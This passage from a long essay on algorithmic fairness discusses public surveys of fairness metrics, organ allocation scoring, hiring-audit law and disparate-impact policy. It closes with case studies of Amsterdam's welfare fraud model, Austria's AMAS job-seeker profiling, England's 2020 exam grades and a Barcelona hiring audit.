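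The 26 participants gave specific answers, producing 128 pairs of feature and metric, each with a threshold. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular features, chosen by 21 participants each, but 15 people also wanted protection for applicants without a registered telephone. The most popular metric, chosen 31 times, was counterfactual fairness, which here means that an applicant's result should stay the same if only one feature changed. In 28 pairs, participants made up their own metric, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose equal approval rates, one of the metrics researchers use most. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and ten changed their priorities during the session.

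The participants were also strict. For foreign workers, those who wanted equal error rates would on average tolerate a gap of 3.2 percentage points, while developers often accept 10. But nobody could use the available data to check whether a model stayed within that limit. The German records divide 1,000 people into foreign workers and everyone else, and one of these groups has only 37 people, so a test set of 200 would contain about seven of them. If five of the seven were good borrowers, the group's true positive rate could only change in steps of 20 percentage points. A statistician would have to ask the participants to reconsider their limit, even though they had answered the value question clearly.

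Equal outcomes also received little support in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), in which survey participants judged a prediction tool from UNOS, a non-profit organisation that works on organ sharing. The researchers estimated the weight participants gave to each of three standards. For race, participants gave only 0.14 to predictions having the same distribution in each group, compared with 0.44 to errors being similar for patients about whom surgeons had made the same decision, and 0.42 to a prediction meaning the same thing in each group. The last two standards closely resemble ProPublica's and Northpointe's, so a court that looked to the public to settle the COMPAS dispute would find nearly equal support for each side.

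### When information changes the answer

In the loan example, the lender refuses a far larger share of good borrowers in B than in A only because more of B's applicants have low scores. This problem, which statisticians call infra-marginality, arises because error rates depend on everyone above or below the cut-off, not just the people near it. Error rates can therefore differ between groups with different distributions of risk, even if the lender treats everyone with the same score alike.

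Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether knowing about such differences affects people's judgements. They asked 85 people, most with some technical background, to rate models that detect cancer in two unnamed racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three joint models, with accuracies of 88% for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% and 78%.

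When participants had no information about the separate models, or knew they were equally accurate, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the unequal joint model the highest average rating. This is strange, because a model that is 88% accurate for both groups would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could build it, or took the separate models as showing what each group could expect. Their preference for the unequal model was also statistically weaker against the 88% model than against the 83% compromise. Participants were most comfortable with the gap when the group with lower accuracy had *more* training data, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain it.

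The study used accuracy as a stand-in for differences in risk, so it tests infra-marginality only indirectly. The 380 people who started the survey were also an unusual sample, recruited through a university's engineering department and data science groups. Still, the same people gave opposite answers depending on what they knew about the cause of a gap. Anyone who commissions a survey about metrics will influence the result by deciding what to tell respondents.

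Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested a different sort of information in two experiments with 1,193 US residents, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants first read that employers or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups. This had no detectable effect on how they rated an algorithm that favoured those groups. My guess is that most Americans already have a view about historical injustice, whereas few have a view about the accuracy of cancer models.

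Participants of all political views liked an algorithm that treated everyone equally and disliked one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about the "affirmative" algorithm, which favoured marginalised people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records, much as a group-specific threshold would. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal-treatment algorithm, and conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, the clear division was by race, with White participants rating it lower than everyone else did. Participants also disagreed about who is marginalised, with about 82% mentioning racial minorities and only 16% mentioning people on low incomes.

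Even the agreement is less useful than it looks, because the equal-treatment algorithm was described ambiguously. Lima and colleagues called it "equally likely to recommend candidates" whatever their group, which could mean that two people with the same score get the same result or that each group has the same approval rate. The lender in the loan example meets the first standard but not the second, since its approval rates are 75% and 25%.

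### Who is asked, and about what

In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) objects to choosing metrics by survey at all, because such surveys assume that people judge fairness well and broadly agree about it. If many respondents are prejudiced, a metric that matches their intuitions will reflect their prejudice. Cooper suggests that the people most affected by a system might deserve more say than the general public. That idea is attractive for loans but harder to apply to bail, where defendants and future victims both have a lot at stake.

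Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, would give perceptions a larger role by requiring a fair system both to pass formal checks and to seem fair to the people subject to it. Their project is at an early theoretical stage, but Lima and colleagues' results suggest a difficulty. The same affirmative hiring tool could seem fair to liberal applicants and unfair to conservative ones.

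The form of the question can also hide what people care about. Researchers often ask people to choose between two options in a particular case, then infer a general rule from many such choices. Suppose someone wants refusals not to fall disproportionately on group B. To choose between lending to an applicant from A and one from B, they would need to know whom else the lender had refused, and the question doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from the answers, however many questions the researcher asks.

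People may also hold two priorities strongly and have no way to rank them, as when one option saves a thousand strangers and the other saves their mother. If the researcher forces them to choose, their answer may be arbitrary. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people directly for their priorities.

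Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues ran workshops with nine employees from five departments at Kiva, the microlending non-profit, between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees discussed how the website should choose which loans to show to lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were most deserving.

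Every group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The popular choices were how many lenders come back to lend again, and how often loans get funded when they are close to expiring or nearly complete. But the groups struggled to say whether the system was fair overall, because nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One employee proposed starting with some weights and adjusting them after seeing the results. No borrowers took part, which matters because getting lenders to return is also an ordinary business target. Staff argued that returning lenders will fund more borrowers. That is probably true in total, but a borrower whose photograph attracts fewer clicks may not benefit.

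### Points for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, has gone much further than any of these studies. Since 2023 it has ranked lung patients by a composite allocation score. The network rates each patient on each goal, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results. In its proposal to the board, OPTN (2021) said the new system should reduce deaths on the waiting list, cut the share of lungs that have to travel by air, reduce geographic disparities and give children better access.

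The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) lists the weights in a 100-point score for allocating lungs. A patient's chance of surviving a year on the waiting list and expected survival over the five years after a transplant count for 25 points each. Being hard to match for biological reasons, such as blood type or height, counts for up to 15. Children get 20 points, people who once donated an organ get 5, and the last 10 depend on how easily the lung can reach the patient.

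These weights determine which patient comes first. In a hypothetical case, a very ill patient is rated 0.8 for urgency and 0.4 for survival after a transplant, and a second patient is rated 0.5 and 0.8. With 25 points for each goal, the first gets 30 and the second 32.5. If urgency counted twice as much as later survival, with the same 50 points in total, the first would get 33.3 and the second 30, so their order would reverse without any change in the medical facts.

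The network set its weights in different ways. It ran a public exercise in which people compared the goals, and several rounds of what it called revealed preference analysis. According to Valapour and colleagues, who studied the proposed score, these analyses led to the weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The committee wanted to see the effects of different weights for urgency, survival after transplant and ease of placement before it chose them, so Valapour and colleagues built several versions of the score and simulated their effects on deaths, survival and transplant programmes.

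This is good evidence for one part of the separation view, because the committee could change a weight without touching the survival estimates, and statisticians could improve the estimates without reopening the argument about children. But it gives little support to the idea that society can settle the value questions before the technical work begins. The people responsible for the values asked for a simulation when they faced the hardest trade-off, between saving the sickest and helping those who will live longest.

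The answer also had to change once the system was running. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that more organs were going to patients out of sequence, and that the rise coincided with the new lung score. In response, the board changed the score by emergency action, and some changes took effect before the formal policy process had finished, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

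Both survival weights fell from 25 to 23.61, and biology fell from 15 to 14.17, which matches raising ease of placement from 10 points to 15 and shrinking every other weight in proportion. Even a change this small can reverse the ranking of two patients. If one patient leads another by 4 points on the other goals combined under the old weights, but the second has a placement rating 0.3 higher, the first is ahead by 1 point overall. Under the new weights, the second is ahead by about 0.7.

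A correlation doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the new score caused the problem. Deciding how much medical priority to give up for a list that staff will actually follow is a question of value, and the board answered it before the consultation had finished.

### Kidneys

Kidney allocation was supposed to follow, and the committee working on it had better tools. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a new algorithm that cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. This let the team compare thousands of policies, and committee members could explore the results on an interactive website.

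With a fast simulator, committee members can say which consequences they want and let an optimiser look for the weights, instead of proposing weights and waiting to learn the consequences. The weights then become a technical result, but members still have to make a value judgement when they set the optimiser's goals and limits. This seems to me an improvement, since "how many more deaths would we accept to reduce travel?" is easier to discuss than "should travel count for 10 or 15?"

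They had not finished by early 2025. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, reported on progress and opened another consultation. Much of the document was about efficiency. In the comments collected in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), some people found the approach promising and fairer. One thought it closely resembled LYFT, an earlier model based on the years of life a transplant would add, which the transplant community had rejected. Another concern was whether tiny differences in score are meaningful, which is partly a statistical question.

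### A ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check these tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The same calculation in the loan example would give B a ratio of 25/75, or 0.33.

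The law sets no acceptable ratio, which leaves employers, job applicants and the press to judge the results. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't require employers to meet that threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. The city did settle smaller questions about how to calculate the ratios. Auditors must compare people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. For tools that produce a score, they count how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses.

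Public scrutiny of audits depends on employers publishing them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not use tools the law covers, but outsiders can't tell, because the law lets employers decide whether their tool counts. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

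### Leaving the detail to standards bodies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It leaves the detail to technical standards, including one on managing bias, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

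Standards bodies are good at specifying how to measure things. If their bias standard also sets the largest acceptable gap, a committee of technical experts, many of them from industry, will have decided a question that elected legislators left open. Otherwise, each provider will have to decide for itself, as in New York. Courts may eventually settle some of these questions by applying existing discrimination law, but they do so case by case and long after the system is built.

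The standards are late. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them so that companies would have standards to follow. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

### The same statistics under a new policy

In the United States, the value judgement has changed. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employment test could be illegal if it disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote this principle, disparate impact, into employment law in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directing agencies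 to give its enforcement low priority.

According to the order, this liability treats any difference in outcomes as presumed discrimination, which pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves. Supporters of the old policy reply that without this liability, an employer can keep a useless test that shuts out one group, as long as nobody can prove intent to discriminate. Lima and colleagues found much the same split among their participants.

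Agencies acted on the order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove it from the rules on credit. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. One suit claims that Workday's screening software disadvantages older applicants, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let that claim go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide.

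A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.33 before the order had the same ratio after it, since the method of calculation didn't change. People on both sides can use the number. The statistics are clearly separate from the values here, but the ratio has little effect on its own. If federal investigators no longer ask for it, some employers will stop calculating it, and nobody will have the evidence if policy changes back.

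### Choosing by an exchange of reasons

Wong (2019), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a way to make these choices when people can't agree. The argument starts from the impossibility results. Since no system can satisfy every reasonable metric, and since each metric favours some people's interests over others', choosing one is a political decision, and those affected should have a say in it. Wong therefore borrows a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care, where people also have more reasonable claims than anyone can meet. A decision is legitimate if it satisfies four conditions:

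- the decision-maker publishes the choice and the reasons for it;
- the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant;
- people can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can revise it;
- a public regulator makes sure that all this happens.

Critics have complained that "fair-minded" is vague. Wong responds by adopting a stricter version from the philosopher Gabriele Badano. Under this version, decision-makers look for the choice most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and may not override a vulnerable person's claim by appealing to overall efficiency.

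In the loan example, the lender had three equally profitable ways to equalise approval rates, ranging from refusing 500 more people in A to making 500 more loans in B, most of which would end in default. Badano's condition requires the lender to compare the complaint of someone refused a loan with that of someone led into debt they couldn't repay. It doesn't determine which is worse, and Wong admits that it can't decide between competing claims. It also doesn't obviously favour the compromise of 500 in each group, which leaves some people with each complaint.

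Wong also rejects voting as a shortcut. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people which inputs a model could fairly use and designed the model around their answers. Wong objects that this only adds up preferences, whereas people show each other respect and learn something by giving reasons and responding to them. The surveys of metrics have the same limitation, although Luo and colleagues at least asked participants to think aloud.

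The four conditions are demanding, and Wong leaves open how to organise the deliberation and whom to include. The lung system probably comes closest to meeting the conditions. The network publishes its weights and its reasons, invites comments, revises the score and answers to a federal agency. New York's law requires employers to publish a ratio but not to give reasons for accepting it. Under Wong's framework, an election victory would not be enough to justify the change in disparate-impact policy. Officials would also have to offer reasons that the applicants who lose protection could accept, and it is hard to imagine what those would be. Supporters of the order could reply that it is just as hard to imagine reasons that would be acceptable to applicants who lose a job to someone with a lower score.

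One objection is that people can't give reasons for or against a metric until they know what it would do. Wong partly concedes this by requiring decision-makers to explain, in plain language, who would gain and who would lose. Someone has to build at least a rough model to find that out. The Kiva staff had no such model and got stuck at this point, whereas the lung committee had simulations and could choose. So the public can't provide a specification before the technical work begins. People need a draft to react to, and whoever prepares the draft decides which options they see.

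## What happened in three public systems

In autumn 2021, Amsterdam's welfare department presented a draft of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, to the city's Participation Council. The council's 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council met city staff three times, won some changes, and then told the city to drop the project. The city went ahead, tried the model on live applications in 2023, and abandoned it that November.

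Amsterdam prepared its welfare fraud model more carefully than most public bodies prepare theirs. It consulted academics, its own data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, tested the model for bias before the launch, and gave journalists several versions of it. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists designed tests and the city ran them on applicants' real records, because privacy law barred it from sharing those records.

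### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and pass the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and treat groups more equally than its staff did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

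The table lists the main choices. The last column is a judgement from the published accounts.

| Choice | Decision | Who made it | Openly a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to score applicants | Yes | The welfare department | Partly |
| Target variable | Whether a past case was "investigation-worthy" | The developers, using investigators' findings | No |
| Inputs | 15, without age, gender or nationality | The developers, with advice from the Participation Council | Yes |
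| Fairness metric | Equal shares of people wrongly flagged | City officials | Yes |
| Which gap to correct | Western and non-Western nationality | The developers | Partly |
| Cut-off | A score above 0.56 | The developers | No |

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. "Investigation-worthy" is a broader target than fraud because it can include honest mistakes. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in a migrant's file, the model, like the health-cost algorithm, could predict its target well and still fail to predict what the institution cared about.

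The inputs included an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, number of registered addresses and previous benefits. The developers left out postcodes as well as the protected attributes, because a postcode can reveal someone's ethnic background. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what had raised a person's score.

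### Choosing what to equalise

The city's metric was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials chose it after considering how a needless investigation affects people, because they wanted every group to bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

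Lighthouse Reports gives several metrics for the city's original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Nothing to investigate, of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

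By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, was higher for Dutch applicants.

Even if the model had fully met the city's metric, it would have wrongly flagged a larger share of honest non-Dutch applicants than of honest Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Wrongly flagging 13.7% of all applicants in each group would therefore have meant flagging 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, against 26% of the Dutch. Equalizing the false positive share spreads the burden evenly over groups, but an honest applicant has more reason to care about the false positive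 rate, which is their chance of being wrongly flagged. The city made its value judgement openly and gave a decent reason for it, but it's doubtful that the metric expressed what officials meant.

### Reweighting the records

In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix this, so they reweighted the training data.

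Suppose that half the people in the training records are non-Western, and that 60% of them and 40% of the Western people are labelled worth investigating. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each combination of group and label would make up a quarter of the records. Non-Western people labelled worth investigating make up 30%, so the developer gives each of them a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. Western people with the same label make up 20%, so each gets 25/20, or 1.25. Among people labelled not worth investigating, non-Western people get 1.25 and Western people get 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled worth investigating, so the model is less likely to use proxies for nationality.

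Like warping, reweighting makes the same correction whether the original difference came from caseworkers' prejudice or was real.

On the test data, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost equal false positive shares. But the developers corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and full-time parents, whom the city had not checked, did worse relative to other applicants than before. The gap in false discovery rates also grew. The impossibility results rule out closing every gap when base rates differ, but a developer can sometimes narrow several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

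### The pilot

Internal tests had suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it. The city had aimed for fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and the chance that an investigation would find something was about the same as with caseworkers.

One cause was probably the training data. More than half of the past cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. If 7% is also the true rate among applicants, and the two populations are otherwise the same, a score of 0.56 greatly overstates an applicant's probability of being investigation-worthy. In records where half the people are investigation-worthy, that score corresponds to odds of 1.27. Among real applicants, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.1, which is a probability of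 9%. For the cut-off to correspond to a 56% probability among applicants, it would have had to be about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

The bias also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged about 66 of the men and 80 of the women (invented figures), chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city was confident that the earlier gap for non-Western applicants, which was much larger, was not due to chance. But after the pilot, it couldn't say with confidence that the model did not discriminate.

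Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

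### The council that wanted no model

The Participation Council persuaded Smart Check's developers to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

No bias test could have answered this argument, which would have some force even against a very accurate model. De Koning thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system ever to approve the idea. De Koning may have been right that they would never approve it, but people who expect investigators at their door have reason for strong feelings, and proportionality is an ordinary legal argument. The elected city council had even less say. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned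 to start the pilot.

The city's later accounts omit the Participation Council's objection. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example of citizen participation, without mentioning that the council asked the city to stop. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

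Subjective labels, an unrepresentative training set and a badly placed cut-off are enough to account for the weak predictions, and better statistical work might have fixed some of this. Confusing values with method explains little of the failure, because officials treated the fairness metric and most of the inputs as value questions and gave reasons for their choices. The confusion did more damage at the start, when the city invited people to comment on how the model should work. They wanted to discuss whether it should exist, and the city treated their objection as design feedback. A better model would have reached more applicants but would not have resolved that dispute.

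### Austria's three tiers

The dispute in Austria was about who deserved help. The public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a system called AMAS to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people into jobs and officials wanted to target the money better. The AMS tested the system with its advisers from late 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021.

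Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, describe the tiers:

| Tier | Rule | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | More than a 66% chance of 90 days' work within seven months | Little support, since these people should find work anyway |
| B, medium chances | Everyone else | The most support |
| C, low chances | Less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years | Mostly help from outside providers |

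Accounts differ on how much support tier C would lose. Achterhold and colleagues write that its members would get no support measures from the AMS itself. PPC Land, reporting on a later court judgment, says they could access 90–95% of the measures, but not expensive specialist training.

The inputs included age, gender, citizenship, education, health, occupation, region, work history and care duties. *Information That Matters* (2024) shows that the system recorded care duties only for women, so a father looking after two children was recorded as having no care duties. In the version for people under 25, care duties lowered a woman's score by 1.05 before the model converted it to a probability, more than a health problem did (0.82). This modelling choice built a view about who looks after children into the data.

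When the main model was found to give women a lower score, the AMS and its head, Johannes Kopf, defended the score as a description of the worse chances employers gave women. They argued that a model that left this out would be less accurate. Kleinberg and Rambachan would agree that the AMS should let the model use gender if that improves its predictions. A lower score could also help the person who receives it. Suppose a man has a 68% chance of finding work soon and a woman with the same record has a 64% chance. He falls in tier A, while she falls in tier B and gets the support that goes with it.

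The same gap hurts women at the other boundary. If the man has a 26% chance by the long-term measure and the woman has 23%, he stays in tier B and she drops to tier C. Even if the description was perfectly accurate, whether women gained or lost depended on where the AMS drew the boundaries and on its decision to spend most on the people in the middle. In Bothmann and colleagues' terms, the defence was about *w* and the objection was largely about *s*.

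Favouring the middle group also required an estimate of how much support would help each person, which the model didn't provide. Achterhold and colleagues add that the AMS's past records already include the effects of the support people received.

### How well AMAS predicted

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults from published coefficients, which were a simplified form of the real procedure. They tested it on survey and administrative records of 678 job seekers under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014.

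The model put 67% of people in the right category. Predicting that none of the young people would find work would have been right equally often, because only about a third of them did by the short-term definition. Only half of the people the model placed in the high tier found work, although the system's documentation had reported a precision of 73%. The model also identified only 15% of those who did find work.

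The bias by gender went the opposite way from what many critics had feared. In the test data, women found work more often than men by 9 percentage points, but the model put women in the high tier more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, and so could have used support, women were also more likely by 19 points to miss out because of an optimistic score. (The under-25 version added 0.20 for being female, while the main model subtracted something.)

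This result is based on very few people. The test set had about 200 job seekers, about 135 of whom did not find work, and the model wrongly placed 7% of these, or about ten people, in the high tier. Nearly all of them were women, if the published rates are right. The study is reasonable evidence that the model predicted poorly for young people in Vienna, but it is weak evidence about gender and doesn't cover the main model.

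The researchers also tried several corrections. The most successful one cut the gender gap in high-tier placements from 19 points to 2, but precision fell from 50% to 38%. They conclude that most corrections improved fairness without compromising performance. That seems generous for this one, since more of the people denied support under it would have needed that support.

### Who was deciding

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. The legal question was whether AMS advisers made the decisions or just followed the score, because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A federal court sided with the AMS that December, a higher court sent the case back in 2023, and on 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers interviewed every client, had training in the system's limits, and could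 override the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still file an extraordinary appeal.

A score may still affect a job seeker after an adviser overrides it. Slides by Allhutter, who has studied the system, include the case of a woman from outside the EU with a 22% score. Her adviser moves her from the low tier to the medium one, but she is discouraged, assumes she needs more training, and delays applying for jobs. The slides also describe advisers as torn between correcting the algorithm and treating it as objective.

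The victory had no practical effect. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything it had developed, worth about €2.5 million, and Kopf said the agency would not revive the project. The court did not have to decide whether care duties should count only for women, or whether the people with the worst prospects should get less.

The AMS confused values with method when it answered an objection about priorities with a claim about accuracy. The claim was also weak, at least for the young people in the 2025 study. But AMAS never went into full use, so nobody can measure the harm it would have done. Even with good predictions and a clear understanding of their role, a service with too little money would still have had to choose whom to leave out.

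### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had much less time. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years'. This was an explicit value judgement by an elected politician. If grades rose sharply, students from other years would look worse than the class of 2020, and universities would have more qualified applicants than places.

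Teachers sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual then worked out how many of each grade a school should get. If *C* is the share of the school's past students who got a particular grade in the subject, the share for 2020 was

$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

Here *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's students from their earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students, and *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could match. Ofqual then assigned the grades in order of the teachers' ranking and made a further adjustment to the national totals.

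Suppose a class has 25 students and nobody at the school has ever got an A*, the top grade, so *C* is 0. This year's students did better in their earlier exams, which raises the expected share of A*s by 2 percentage points. That amounts to half an A* for the class, so its best student may well get an A, however brilliant. If 4% of past students failed, one student in this class will probably fail too, even if the teachers expected all 25 to pass.

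The formula didn't work for small classes, because a few past results don reliably predict the next ones. Ofqual used the teachers' grades where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, and gave them some weight where it had up to about 15. The reason was statistically sound, but teachers' grades were more generous on average, and private schools have more small classes. When Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August, the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, by 2 points at state comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. About 39% of all A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments.

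Students protested, many of them because they had lost university places. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let every student keep the teachers' grade if it was higher. About 38% of grades in England were A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019, so the aim Williamson had set in March was not met.

Ofqual could have kept the national distribution without keeping each school near its past results, by lowering all teachers' grades by a similar amount until the totals matched. Ofqual fairly objected that schools that graded honestly would have lost out to schools that didn't. It also had a methodological reason for its own approach, which did well when Ofqual compared how accurately different models reproduced the 2019 results. But average accuracy across all students doesn't determine which students should bear the errors, and the formula put many of them on strong students in schools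 with weak records.

In April, Ofqual held a public consultation that asked about giving a school's record more weight than its teachers' grades. But the question was about standardisation, and few people could have worked out from it what would happen to the best chemistry student in a struggling school.

Missing data would have caused errors under any model. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model predicted the exact A-level grade for only about half to two-thirds of students in most large subjects. Those tests ranked students by their real exam marks, because teachers had not ranked anyone that year, so accuracy was probably lower with teachers' rankings. Thousands of students were bound to get a grade they would not have got in an exam. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept the approach.

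Of the three systems, this one shows the clearest harm from a value judgement inside a technical step. The rule about schools came with a measure of predictive accuracy, and ministers defended the results as robust until students could see who had lost out. If the choice in April had been explicitly between trusting schools' records and trusting teachers, it might have led to the same formula, but the people making it would have known what they were choosing.

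### An audit of a whole hiring process

All three systems attracted attention because of a model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a public service in which software is only one part. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, finds candidates for local employers. An employer submits a vacancy, an analyst turns it into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from which the employer hires. The audit, published in August 2026, divides this process into seven stages and covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

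Overall, the results by gender look fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Inside the process, they look different:

| Shortlisted | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Three of these ratios are below the US warning level of 0.8. The data included no candidates over 55, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

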